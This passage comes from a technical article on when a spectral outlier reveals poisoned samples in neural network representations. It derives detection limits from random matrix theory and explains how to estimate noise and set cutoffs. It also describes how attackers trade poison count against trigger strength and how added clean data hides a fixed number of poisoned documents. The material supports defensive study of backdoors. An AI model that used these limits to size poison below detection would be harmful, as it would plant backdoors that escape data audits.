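| Population eigenvalue, 1+θ | 1+√γ | 1.5 |
| Sample eigenvalue | (1+√γ)² | 2.25 |

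A population eigenvalue can therefore lie within the range of the noise eigenvalues and still produce a visible outlier. The spike of θ = 1 has a population eigenvalue of 2, which is below the bulk edge of 2.25, but sampling raises it to 2.5.

*EigenTrack* (2025), which uses the spectra of a language model's internal activations to detect hallucinations, treats the last two rows as equivalent. It gives σ²(1+√γ) as the critical strength and equates this with a population eigenvalue above σ²(1+√γ)². At γ = 0.25, the second version would require θ > 1.25 instead of θ > 0.5 and would wrongly count the spike of θ = 1 as invisible. *Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of learning from private data, correctly gives the critical added variance as σ²√γ. It warns that this number has no clear meaning if the bulk of the real data has a different shape, as it does when clean variances are unequal.

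### The same threshold from the measured group means

A second derivation is shorter and shows what to do with a mean shift measured from data. In noise units, the decomposition of the sample covariance is

S = W + hhᵀ,

where W is the average of the two groups' sample covariances, weighted by group size, and h is the measured mean shift multiplied by √(ε(1−ε))/σ. The measured shift contains the true one plus the chance difference w, so h = √θv + w. Its squared length is close to θ+γ, since v and w are nearly perpendicular.

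For Gaussian noise, the group means are independent of the scatter within the groups, so h is independent of W. Adding hhᵀ to W creates an eigenvalue at z where

1 + hᵀ(W − zI)⁻¹h = 0.

W has the same bulk as clean noise, so the product on the left tends to (θ+γ)m(z). The condition becomes m(z) = −1/(θ+γ), which gives the same z as before. At the bulk edge m(z) is −1/(√γ+γ), and beyond it m(z) is closer to zero. An outlier therefore exists if

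θ + γ > √γ + γ.

The left side is the spike calculated from measured means, which inflate it by γ. An analyst who calculates the spike this way from candidate poison labels should therefore compare it with √γ+γ, or subtract γ before comparing it with √γ. A random split of clean data gives a measured spike of about γ, which is too small to produce an outlier. With as many samples as dimensions (γ = 1), the measured spike must exceed 2.

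This assumes the analyst did not choose the labels using the same representations. Splitting the data along its own top eigenvector would make the groups look further apart than a random split would.

### Which theorems cover a poisoned dataset

The threshold takes its name from Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. They wanted to explain datasets in which a few sample eigenvalues stand apart from the rest, such as 162 recordings of a speech sound, each measured at 256 points. The statistician Iain Johnstone had proposed a model for such data in which all but a few population eigenvalues are equal, and had left open how large an exceptional one must be to show. Baik and colleagues found the critical value 1+√γ for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions. (In their notation, γ² is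 the number of samples per dimension, so their 1/γ is √γ here.)

Complex data, in which each measurement has a real and an imaginary part, occur in wireless communication, but network representations are real-valued. Baik and colleagues conjectured that the critical value would be the same for real data. They acknowledged that this value came out of the details of the computation and that they did not yet have an intuitive explanation for it.

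Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, confirmed the critical value and the position of the outlier for real and complex data. Their proof requires only a finite fourth moment, not Gaussian data, and covers every aspect ratio. They checked the formula on simulated data with population eigenvalues of 3 and 4 (θ = 2 and θ = 3). At γ = 0.5, the formula predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67.

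| Simulated data | Dimensions | Samples | Outlier for θ = 2 | Outlier for θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | – | – | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Gaussian | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3.78 | 4.59 |
| Values of ±1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3.76 | 4.67 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 200 | 3.55 | 4.66 |
| Values of ±1 | 100 | 200 | 3.62 | 4.71 |

The limit formula works well here even with only 100 dimensions, where the largest error is about 0.2. But both spikes are far above the threshold of 0.71, so the simulations don't test the formula near the transition.

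In *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, Patterson, Price and Reich (2006) used the theory to ask when genetic data would reveal that a sample comes from two populations. They found that, for a given dataset size, a difference between the populations is essentially undetectable slightly below the threshold and easy to detect slightly above it, so a researcher can predict how much data a study needs. *Genetic Classification of Populations Using Supervised Learning* identifies this as the BBP transition. It adds that the developers of the genetic software conjectured that no method, presumably among those that work without labels, could do better. The theorems here concern only eigenvalues, so they don't settle that conjecture.

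A two-group dataset does not quite meet the assumptions of Baik and Silverstein, who build each sample by multiplying a fixed matrix by a vector of independent, identically distributed numbers. That construction cannot produce the two-group model with Gaussian noise, in which the coordinate along Δ follows a mixture of two Gaussians and every coordinate perpendicular to Δ follows a single Gaussian.

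Bai and Yao (2008), in *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model*, allow the exceptional coordinate to have its own distribution, provided it has a finite fourth moment and is independent of the others. A mixture with Gaussian noise satisfies this, because rotating the axes so that one points along Δ keeps the coordinates independent. With other noise, rotation usually destroys the independence. Their theorem also requires more samples than dimensions. A companion work, *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (2008), deals with unequal clean variances.

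*The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2012) applies most directly to the matrix Y = G + √(nθ)vuᵀ, because it covers rectangular noise matrices with a low-rank matrix added. For Gaussian noise and a fixed rank-one addition, the square of its limit for the largest singular value is (1+θ)(1+γ/θ), and the threshold is again √γ. Transposing the matrix gives the case of more dimensions than samples.

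Their main theorems assume that u and v are drawn at random from a distribution satisfying a log-Sobolev inequality, which two-valued labels violate. But they remark that the results also hold for any fixed low-rank matrix if rotations leave the distribution of the noise unchanged, as they do for Gaussian noise. We can rotate the n sample axes to turn the vector of poison labels into any other vector of the same length without changing the distribution of the noise or the eigenvalues of YYᵀ. So it doesn't matter that the labels take only two values, or that most of them are equal.

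In this model, the poisoned fraction and the separation affect the sample eigenvalues only through θ, in datasets of any size. For example, 1% poison at a separation of about 10σ and 50% poison at 2σ both give θ = 1. If two such datasets have the same number of samples and dimensions, their eigenvalues follow exactly the same distribution, so an analyst cannot tell from the eigenvalues alone whether an outlier comes from a few distant samples or many nearby ones.

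## How poison rate, separation, dimension and sample size trade off

The condition ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² > √(p/n) links four quantities, so anyone who knows three of them can work out the detection limit for the fourth.

### Solving for each quantity

| Unknown | An outlier eigenvalue appears if |
|---|---|
| Separation | ‖Δ‖ > σ(p/n)^(1/4) / √(ε(1−ε)) |
| Poisoned fraction | ε > ½(1 − √(1−4c)), where c = σ²√(p/n)/‖Δ‖² |
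| Sample size | n > p/θ² |
| Dimension | p < nθ² |

With 5,000 samples in 512 dimensions, √(p/n) is 0.32. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, ε(1−ε) is 0.0099, so ‖Δ‖² has to exceed 0.32σ²/0.0099, or about 32σ². The smallest detectable separation is therefore about 5.7σ.

The smallest detectable poisoned fraction is the smaller root of ε² − ε + c = 0. Above the larger root, the clean samples are too rare to produce a spike. In the same dataset, poison at a separation of 10σ shows once it makes up 0.32% of the samples, or about 16 of them. The threshold rises to 2.0% at 4σ and 8.8% at 2σ. When poison is rare, c approximates the threshold well. At 4σ, it gives 2.00%, compared with the exact value of 2.04%.

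The equation has no solution if c exceeds ¼, the maximum of ε(1−ε). A separation below 2σ(p/n)^(1/4), here 1.13σ, therefore leaves no outlier at any poisoned fraction. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (Banks, Moore and colleagues, 2017) gives the transition for clusters of equal size. For two clusters, the squared distance of each centre from the overall mean, in noise units, must exceed √(p/n). The centres are twice as far from each other as from the mean, so this condition gives the same floor.

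In the last two rows of the table, 5% of the samples are poisoned at a separation of 4σ, so θ = 0.76. The analyst needs 1/θ² = 1.73 samples per dimension. A representation with 1,000 dimensions requires about 1,730 samples, and 5,000 samples are enough for up to about 2,890 dimensions.

These limits are much lower than those for sorting the samples into the right groups. Ndaoud (2018), in *Sharp optimal recovery in the two component Gaussian Mixture Model*, derived a formula for the separation needed to label every sample correctly when the two groups are about equally large. With 5,000 samples in 512 dimensions, the formula gives 8.3σ, more than seven times the separation at which the spike appears.

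### Exchange rates

When poison is rare, θ is close to ε‖Δ‖²/σ², so halving the poisoned fraction halves the spike strength. To make the spike visible again, something else has to change by one of these amounts:

- the separation grows by a factor of √2;
- the number of samples grows by a factor of four, with the poisoned fraction unchanged at its new value;
- the dimension falls to a quarter, with the separation unchanged.

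The first row below is a starting case. The next three rows each use half its poisoned fraction and show the three exchanges in the same order.

| Dimension p | Samples n | Poisoned fraction ε | Poison count k | Least separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 5.7σ |
| 512 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 25 | 8.0σ |
| 512 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 5.7σ |
| 128 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 25 | 5.7σ |
| 512 | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 1.9σ |
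| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 25σ |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.0σ |

The smallest detectable separation falls slowly as sample size grows, in proportion to the inverse fourth root. Halving that separation requires sixteen times as many samples at the same poisoned fraction, or about four times the poisoned fraction at the same sample size.

In 4,096 dimensions, a separation of 25σ is less than half the distance at which a clean sample typically lies from the clean mean, which is 64σ. If the shift were spread evenly over the coordinates, it would move each one by 0.4σ.

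The table gives the separations at which an outlier first exists in the large-sample limit, but detecting it in practice takes a larger separation. In an experiment in *Spectrum Is Not Enough* with p/n = 0.191, the threshold spike strength is 0.44. The test included a margin to guard against chance fluctuations, and it flagged the spike only at a strength of about 0.96. For a given poisoned fraction, that corresponds to a separation almost 50% larger than the threshold separation.

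An attacker who uses fewer poisoned samples needs a stronger trigger, and how much stronger depends on how the model learns. Seddik and Seddik calculated the trigger strength α that a successful attack needs when the poisoned fraction π is small. For a linear model, success depends on πα², which also sets the trigger's contribution to the spike. An attacker who cuts the poisoned fraction a hundredfold must make the trigger ten times as strong, which leaves that contribution unchanged. If the model learns features, success depends on πα⁴ instead. The same cut then requires a trigger only 3.2 times as strong, and the trigger's contribution to the spike falls to a tenth. This comparison applies to the covariance of the inputs, since training may enlarge the shift in the representation.

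### A fixed number of poisoned samples

So far, a larger dataset has meant proportionally more poison. That is realistic if the analyst collects more data from the same contaminated source. But an attacker may have placed a fixed number of documents on the web, and a developer who then adds clean data from elsewhere only lowers the poisoned fraction. Multiplying the condition by n and writing k for εn gives the form that applies here:

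**k(1−ε)‖Δ‖² > σ²√(pn).**

When the poison rate is fixed, the smallest detectable separation depends on n and p through the ratio p/n, so it shrinks as samples are added. If the number of poisoned samples is fixed instead, it depends on the product pn, and adding clean samples increases it. Once the clean samples greatly outnumber the poisoned ones, the factor 1−ε is close to one and the smallest detectable separation grows like n^(1/4).

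In Granziol and Flynn's form of the data matrix, the poison adds a rank-one part whose singular value is the trigger strength times the square root of the poison count. Adding clean samples leaves this part unchanged but gives the noise more columns, and the noise's largest singular value grows like σ(√n+√p). With centred data, the shift has singular value √(k(1−ε))‖Δ‖, which must exceed σ(pn)^(1/4) to produce an outlier.

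*Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering* (Dong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, starting from the fact that a sample covariance matrix is half the average of (xᵢ−xⱼ)(xᵢ−xⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs of samples. If both samples belong to the same group, the group mean cancels in the difference and the pair carries no information about Δ. Only mixed pairs do, and they make up a share 2ε(1−ε) of all pairs, which gives the spike its factor ε(1−ε). With 250 poisoned samples, about 0.5% of pairs are mixed in a dataset of 100,000 samples and about 0.005% in a dataset of 10 million.

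The next table compares the two regimes in 4,096 dimensions. They coincide at 100,000 samples, where 250 poisoned samples make up 0.25%.

| Samples n | Fixed count: ε for k = 250 | Least separation | Fixed rate: k for ε = 0.25% | Least separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 5.1σ | 25 | 16σ |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 9.0σ | 250 | 9.0σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 16σ | 2,500 | 5.1σ |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | 28σ | 25,000 | 2.8σ |

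Poison at a separation of 12σ would produce an outlier eigenvalue in a dataset of 100,000 samples. If the developer then added 900,000 clean samples, the outlier would disappear, even though the poisoned samples would all still be there. Whether a dataset is large enough for poison to show therefore depends on how the number of poisoned samples grows with the size of the dataset. That number must grow at least as fast as √n to keep the same separation visible, so a hundred times as much data needs ten times as many poisoned samples.

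The fixed-count regime matters for language models because Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested. Their largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as their smallest. In a representation of fixed dimension, that much extra data would a little more than double the smallest detectable separation.

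Some published guarantees make small groups look even harder to find than this. Qing (2026), in *Fast estimation of Gaussian mixture components via centering and singular value thresholding*, estimates the number of groups in a dataset by counting the singular values above √n+√p, in noise units, plus a slowly growing margin. Without the margin, this cutoff is the bulk edge expressed as a singular value. For two groups, Qing proved that the count is reliable if the separation exceeds

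2√2 κ(√n+√p+t)σ/√k,

where t is the margin and κ, which is at least 1, grows as the group centres become more nearly collinear. For 250 poisoned samples among 10 million in 4,096 dimensions, with t = log n, this comes to at least 580σ, about twenty times the BBP limit of 28σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an analyst should not quote it as a detection limit. Qing's simulations include a smallest group of only 20 samples in a million.

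### Examining only part of the dataset

Removing clean samples can reveal the poison. If the analyst examines a subset that contains all the poisoned samples, then in the fixed-count form k stays the same and n shrinks. The ‖Δ‖² needed for an outlier falls in proportion to √n, as long as poison is still rare in the subset. A subset one hundredth the size of the dataset lowers the needed ‖Δ‖² by a factor of 10 and the needed separation by a factor of 3.2.

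Spectral-signature methods already do this when they analyse one class at a time, as *SCRUB-FL* describes. For the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images from earlier, represented in 512 dimensions, the smallest detectable separation is 3.2σ in the whole training set of 50,000 images and 1.9σ in the target class of 5,500. The required ‖Δ‖² falls by a factor of 2.8, slightly less than the rule's √9.1 = 3.0, because poison is no longer rare within the class. The calculation treats the separation as the same in both cases, although it can change with the comparison group.

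Shrinking the subset eventually stops helping, because the overall mean moves towards the poisoned group. With k fixed, the ‖Δ‖² needed for detection is proportional to √n/(1−k/n). This is smallest at n = 3k, when a third of the samples are poisoned, and the minimum detectable separation is then about 1.61σ(p/k)^(1/4). For 250 poisoned samples in 4,096 dimensions, the best subset has 750 samples and can reveal separations down to about 3.2σ. Below that separation, no choice of clean comparison samples will produce an outlier eigenvalue in this representation.

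An analyst rarely knows that a subset contains all the poison. If it contains a share f of the dataset and a share g of the poisoned samples, the ‖Δ‖² needed for detection changes by a factor of √f/g when poison is rare, so the subset helps only if g > √f. For example, a filter that keeps 1% of a text collection must keep more than 10% of the poisoned documents. If it keeps 40% of the poisoned documents, the minimum detectable separation is halved. With 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, that minimum falls from 28σ to 14σ.

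For data without class labels, the filter might use the source website, the date of collection or the contributor. It should not use the representation that the analyst will test, because selecting samples that lie far out in some direction raises the variance in that direction even when the data are clean.

A random subset keeps equal shares of the clean and the poisoned samples, so g = f and the needed ‖Δ‖² rises by a factor of 1/√f. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved this in *How to reduce dimension with PCA and random projections?* for several ways of shrinking a dataset before principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for computing the top eigenvectors of its covariance. If a share ξ of the samples remains, the threshold rises from √(p/n) to √(p/(nξ)). (Their theorem has the signal strength d where their derivation has d², which corresponds to θ.) One of their simulations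 reduced 4,000 samples in 800 dimensions to 400 samples, which raises the threshold from 0.45 to 1.41. The measured eigenvalues and eigenvectors agreed well with the theory.

The result for plain random sampling assumes that the signal is spread over many samples, but rare poison is concentrated in a few. A random subset of 10,000 of the 10 million documents has a 78% chance of containing none of the 250 poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues recommend randomized transforms that mix all the samples and then keep some of the mixtures. These transforms weaken the spike by the same amount on average as plain random sampling, but they don't depend on which individual samples are kept.

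### Reducing the number of dimensions

The analyst can also lower p by projecting the data onto m perpendicular directions chosen in advance. The noise variance in each remaining direction is still σ², and the threshold falls from √(p/n) to √(m/n). But the projection also discards part of the shift. If it keeps a share q of ‖Δ‖², the condition becomes

qθ > √(m/n).

Compared with θ > √(p/n), this is easier to meet only if

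**q > √(m/p).**

Projecting from 4,096 dimensions to 1,024 helps only if the projection keeps more than half of ‖Δ‖². A random projection keeps about m/p of it, which is a quarter here. Because m/p is always less than the required √(m/p), a random projection makes the spike harder to detect.

| Dimensions kept, out of 4,096 | Share of ‖Δ‖² needed to break even | Share a random projection keeps | Effect of a random projection on least separation |
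|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50% | 25% | 1.4 times as large |
| 256 | 25% | 6.3% | 2 times as large |
| 64 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 2.8 times as large |

The theorem of Yang and colleagues gives the same loss when samples and dimensions swap roles, since transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values. They also found that projections with independent Gaussian entries preserve the signal less well than projections onto perpendicular directions. An analyst who uses random projection to save memory should therefore include the loss when calculating the detection limit. Substituting m for p in the original formula without accounting for the lost part of Δ would make the limit appear to improve when it has worsened.

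Projection can help if the shift is concentrated in a few known directions. Suppose earlier work had found that 64 of 4,096 neurons respond to a family of triggers. If the new shift lies entirely within those 64, restricting the analysis to them lowers the ‖Δ‖² needed for detection eightfold.

If the directions are unknown, the analyst can try to find them from the data. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, recommend expressing the data in a basis where the signal occupies few coordinates, keeping the coordinates with the largest sample variances, and then applying PCA. They tested this on 1,024 simulated samples of a curve with three peaks, measured at 2,048 points. Their method kept 372 coordinates of a wavelet basis, chosen to hold 99.5% of the estimated variance in excess of noise, although 43% would have been enough by the rule above. The average squared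 error of the estimated curve was about 13 times smaller than with ordinary PCA, but part of that gain may come from a final step that removes small coefficients. Because the spike strength was 100 and the threshold was 1.4, ordinary PCA could also detect the spike, so the experiment shows only that the method estimates the direction more accurately.

The affected coordinates must also be found from the data. If the shift is spread evenly over s coordinates, the variance of each rises by θσ²/s. The sample variance of a clean coordinate fluctuates by about σ²√(2/n), so the affected coordinates stand out only if θ is larger than roughly s/√n. This improves on the ordinary threshold of √(p/n) only if s is smaller than about √p, which is 64 when p = 4,096. In *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems*, Jin, Ke and Wang (2015) analysed two equal groups in far more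 dimensions than samples and found the same boundary, apart from logarithmic factors. Their guarantees use ordinary PCA when the shift is spread over more than about √p coordinates, and select coordinates by variance in many of the sparser cases.

Choosing the directions by PCA on the same data does not lower the threshold. Projecting a dataset onto its own top principal components keeps the direction of greatest variance, so the largest eigenvalue does not change. If the analyst then calculates the bulk edge from the reduced dimension, clean data will appear poisoned. With 5,000 clean samples in 4,096 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.6σ². It is still 3.6σ² after a reduction to the top 256 components, but the bulk-edge formula with 256 in place of 4,096 gives 1.5σ².

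## Running the calculation on a dataset, with a margin for finite samples

An analyst with a dataset knows p and n but has to estimate σ². The largest noise eigenvalue also varies between datasets, so the bulk edge alone is not a safe cutoff. The analyst chooses the samples and the layer, centres the data, estimates σ², and computes the bulk edge. They then compare the top eigenvalue with the edge plus a margin, and report the smallest shift that this comparison could have detected.

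### Choosing and centring the samples

The analyst should choose the samples and the layer before looking at any spectrum. Someone who tests ten classes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Testing each class at a 0.5% false-alarm rate keeps that chance at or below 5%.

The number n must count independent samples. If a dataset of 2,000 samples consists of 1,000 distinct ones that each appear twice, its covariance matrix is the same as that of the 1,000. In 500 dimensions the bulk edge is then 2.91σ². An analyst who used n = 2,000 would put the edge at 2.25σ² and flag clean data as poisoned. Similarly, p should count only coordinates that vary, which excludes neurons that are inactive on every sample.

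The next step is to subtract the sample mean from every sample.

### Estimating the noise variance

The simplest estimate of σ² is the average of all p eigenvalues, including any zeros, which equals the average variance of the coordinates. The test statistic is then the top eigenvalue divided by this average. *Performance of Statistical Tests for Single Source Detection using Random Matrix Theory* (2009) derives the same ratio as the likelihood-ratio test for one signal in noise of unknown variance. The spike itself raises the average by a factor of 1+θ/p. This has little effect when there is one weak spike, but several strong directions of ordinary variation can inflate the estimate enough to make the test miss the poison.

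Leaving out the largest eigenvalues before averaging causes the opposite error. Passemier, Li and Yao (2013), in *On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis*, calculated this bias, which for a single spike above the threshold is

−σ²γ(1+1/θ)/(p−1).

The downward bias arises because the outlier eigenvalue exceeds the population variance along Δ by σ²γ(1+1/θ), and removing the outlier removes that excess noise too. In one of their simulations, with three spikes, 100 samples in 100 dimensions and a true variance of 4, the uncorrected estimate averaged 3.85 and the corrected one 4.00. The correction requires the number and strengths of the spikes, which the analyst has to estimate. *A universal test on spikes in a high-dimensional generalized spiked model* (2022) finds the same bias in a more general model and also derives a correction.

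A third option is to estimate σ² from the middle of the spectrum, which a few spikes barely affect. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, use the median singular value. In terms of eigenvalues, their estimate is the median eigenvalue divided by the median of the Marchenko–Pastur law with σ² = 1, which is about 0.92 at γ = 0.25. Ke, Ma and Lin (2020), in *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix*, use more of the data. They discard the top and bottom 20% of the nonzero eigenvalues, plot the rest against the values that the same law predicts for their ranks, and estimate σ² as the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin.

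On 1,000 simulated samples in 500 dimensions, with σ² = 2 and ten directions of variance 5.4, the fit estimated σ² as 2.04, while the average of all eigenvalues has an expected value of 2.07. Much stronger spikes would have raised the average further but hardly changed the fit, because ten spikes can move each middle eigenvalue up by at most ten places in the ranking.

The table shows the calculated biases for 2,000 samples in 500 dimensions, with σ² = 1 and a spike of θ = 0.76.

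| Estimate of σ² | Bias | Resulting bulk edge (true value 2.250) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eigenvalues | +0.15% | 2.253 |
| Average without the largest | −0.12% | 2.247 |
| Median, or fit to the middle 60% | between 0 and about +0.3% | 2.250 to 2.257 |

All three estimates are adequate here, but on clean data, leaving out the largest eigenvalue lowers the estimate by 0.25%, which makes a false alarm more likely. If the data may contain strong spikes, estimating from the middle of the spectrum is safest, provided the rest of the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. Plotting the fitted curve over the eigenvalues is a quick way to check that it does.

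### The margin above the bulk edge

In clean Gaussian data, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the bulk edge by an amount proportional to

σ²n^(−2/3)γ^(−1/6)(1+√γ)^(4/3),

called an edge unit below. Measured in edge units from the bulk edge, it follows the Tracy–Widom distribution when n and p are large. Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, lists the percentiles of this distribution, which give a cutoff for any false-alarm rate. With 2,000 samples in 500 dimensions and σ² = 1, an edge unit is 0.0136.

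| Share of clean datasets above the cutoff | Edge units from the bulk edge | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.27 | 2.233 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 2.256 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 2.263 |
| 1% | 2.02 | 2.278 |

About 17% of clean datasets have an eigenvalue above the bare edge of 2.250, so Ke and colleagues add a Tracy–Widom margin. They recommend a 10% false-alarm rate for most purposes, but someone who will accuse a data supplier of poisoning probably wants a lower rate.

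The distribution is accurate even for small datasets. Ma improved the approximation by subtracting ½ from both n and p in the formulas, and simulated 40,000 noise matrices at each of several sizes. With 100 samples in 25 dimensions, 98.9% of the largest eigenvalues fell below the nominal 99% point. For the dataset in the table, subtracting ½ moves the edge by only about 0.1 edge units.

An error in σ² can matter more. Overestimating it by 1% raises the edge by 0.0225, or 1.7 edge units. The edge unit shrinks as the dataset grows, so with ten times as many samples and dimensions, the same error is almost eight edge units.

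### A worked case: 2,000 samples in 500 dimensions

Suppose 5% of these samples are poisoned and σ = 1. As before, an aspect ratio of 0.25 puts the bulk edge at 2.25 and the threshold spike strength at 0.5. Since ε(1−ε) is 0.0475, the threshold separation is √(0.5/0.0475) = 3.24. The outlier formula then predicts the following.

| Separation ‖Δ‖ | Spike strength θ | Predicted top eigenvalue | Edge units above the bulk edge |
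|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.43 | 2.250 (no outlier) | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.58 | 2.262 | 0.8 |
| 4.0 | 0.76 | 2.339 | 6.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.96 | 2.472 | 16 |

A separation of 3.5 is above the BBP threshold, but the predicted outlier falls below both the 5% and the 1% cutoffs, so an analyst would probably miss it. At a separation of 4, the predicted outlier is well above both cutoffs. Crossing the threshold is therefore necessary in the large-sample limit but not enough in practice.

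This is because the outlier eigenvalue rises slowly above the bulk edge as the spike strengthens. Just above the threshold, its height above the edge is about σ²(θ−√γ)²/√γ, so a small excess in spike strength produces a much smaller excess in the eigenvalue. Ke and colleagues give √γ + n^(−1/3) as a strength at which the outlier separates from the bulk with high probability in large samples. That strength is 0.579 here, and the separation of 3.5 just meets it, so the rule is useful for seeing how the margin shrinks as n grows but not for setting a cutoff.

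Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, showed that a finite dataset has no sharp transition. Near the threshold, the eigenvalue due to the signal and the largest one due to noise can change places, and the top eigenvector then suddenly points in a random direction. *Sample eigenvalue based detection of high dimensional signals in white noise* (2007) similarly describes detection from eigenvalues alone as increasingly difficult, "if not impossible", around the threshold. Even at a separation of 4, the predicted angle between the top eigenvector and Δ is about 49°, so the analyst would have only a rough idea of the shift's direction.

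### How often the test would find the poison

The comparison so far uses the outlier's predicted position, but the outlier fluctuates too. Baik and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue's fluctuations shrink like n^(−2/3) below the threshold but only like n^(−1/2) above it. The analyst needs the size of these fluctuations to calculate the test's power, which is the probability that it flags a poisoned dataset.

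Johnstone and Nadler (2013), in *Roy's Largest Root Test Under Rank-One Alternatives*, compared two kinds of strong signal. The top eigenvalue fluctuates less when groups have fixed means than when each sample's position along the signal direction follows a bell curve. For Gaussian noise, the difference can be calculated near the threshold too. The eigenvalues depend on the positions only through the sum of their squares, which varies for bell-curve positions but is constant for a fixed number of poisoned samples. Removing that source of variation from the bell-curve result leaves an approximate variance for the outlier of

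2σ⁴(1−γ/θ²)(1+2θ+γ)/n.

At a separation of 4, the standard deviation is 0.040, or about three edge units. The predicted outlier of 2.339 is 1.5 standard deviations above the 1% cutoff, so the test should flag about 94% of such datasets. At a separation of 3.5, the spike is too close to the threshold for this normal approximation to be reliable, so simulation is better.

Johnstone and Nadler also give a formula for the average top eigenvalue, but it assumes a strong signal and would be misleading here. At a separation of 4 it gives about 2.15, which is below the bulk edge.

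To find the detection limit, the analyst first finds the spike strength whose predicted outlier equals the cutoff L. Solving the outlier formula for θ gives

θ = ½(x + √(x²−4γ)), where x = L/σ² − 1 − γ.

The predicted outlier reaches the 1% cutoff when θ is 0.63 and the separation is 3.65, but the observed outlier would then fall below the cutoff about half the time. For 95% power, the predicted outlier must be 1.645 standard deviations above the cutoff. This requires θ ≈ 0.77 and a separation of about 4.0, or 24% more than the threshold separation.

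A cutoff designed for another purpose can give a much worse detection limit. Gavish and Donoho derived their cutoff to minimize the error in reconstructing a low-rank matrix from noisy data, so it discards components that are detectable but too noisy to improve the reconstruction. At γ = 0.25 and σ = 1, it corresponds to an eigenvalue of 3.09. A 5% poisoned group would need a separation of about 6.0 for its predicted outlier to reach it.

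### An injected spike in a study of private learning

The test in *Spectrum Is Not Enough* (October 2026) flagged a simulated spike only well above the asymptotic threshold. The study used 4,096 samples in 784 dimensions (p/n = 0.191) and described the spike by an amplitude s. The spike adds variance s² along one direction to noise with variance 1−s² in every direction, so its strength in noise units is s²/(1−s²), not s².

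| Amplitude s | Spike strength θ | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.551 | 0.44 | asymptotic threshold |
| 0.661 | 0.78 | threshold from the cruder approximation s = (p/n)^(1/4) |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | approximate point at which the study's test flagged the spike |

Much of the 2.2-fold gap in strength between the first and last rows probably comes from the study's chosen margin. The outlier formula predicts an eigenvalue about three edge units above the bulk edge at s = 0.6 and about 34 above it at s = 0.7. A Tracy–Widom cutoff with a 1% false-alarm rate would probably have flagged the spike more than half the time at s = 0.6. The factor of 2.2 therefore does not apply to other tests.

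### Checking the pipeline by simulation

Errors in centring, normalization or the poisoned fraction can shift the result by more than the margin. A simulation with known answers can reveal these errors and measure detection power near the threshold, where the formulas are least accurate.

An example from Gavish and Donoho is a good first test of the eigenvalue code. They take a 100 × 100 matrix that is zero except for the first two diagonal entries, 1.7 and 2.5, and add Gaussian noise with variance 1/100 to every entry. The formula predicts top singular values of about 2.29 and 2.90, with the bulk edge at 2.

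The main simulation should use the n and p of the real dataset:

1. Generate n samples of p independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1.
2. Choose exactly k = εn samples and add the same vector Δ to each. Its direction doesn't matter.
3. Run the code used on the real data, including the centring and the estimate of σ², and record the two largest eigenvalues and whether the test flags the dataset.
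4. Repeat for separations from zero to about twice the threshold, with a few hundred datasets at each separation and at least 1,000 at zero.

The second step keeps k, the number of poisoned samples, fixed. If each sample were instead poisoned independently with probability 5%, k would have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10. In the worked case at a separation of 4, this would raise the predicted standard deviation of the top eigenvalue from 0.040 to 0.056. Letting k vary is appropriate only if the analyst wants the limit to allow for an uncertain poison count.

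Many repetitions are needed because the outlier varies so much. *Spectrum Is Not Enough* averaged three random datasets at each amplitude, enough to show the overall curve but too few to measure power near the threshold. With 1,000 datasets at zero separation, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% should produce about ten false alarms, enough to reveal a badly wrong cutoff.

The analyst can then plot the average top eigenvalue against θ and overlay the prediction, which is flat at the bulk edge up to the threshold and then rises along the outlier formula. The simulated curve should bend gradually where the prediction has a corner. Its flat part should lie slightly below the edge, because the median of the largest noise eigenvalue is 1.27 edge units below it. The second eigenvalue should stay near the edge throughout.

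Discrepancies help locate a mistake. If the flat part is at the wrong height, the likely cause is an error in the estimate of σ², the sample count or the normalization of the covariance matrix. If the flat part is right but the curve rises at the wrong separation, the conversion from ε and Δ to θ is probably wrong. Increasing n and p together should sharpen the bend and move it closer to √γ. *Spectrum Is Not Enough* observed this convergence at p/n = 0.25.

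A second plot shows the share of datasets flagged at each separation. The detection limit is the separation at which this share reaches the desired power, such as 95%. The analyst can also add Δ to k samples of real data believed to be clean, because the spectra of clean real data often do not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law.

### Reporting a detection limit

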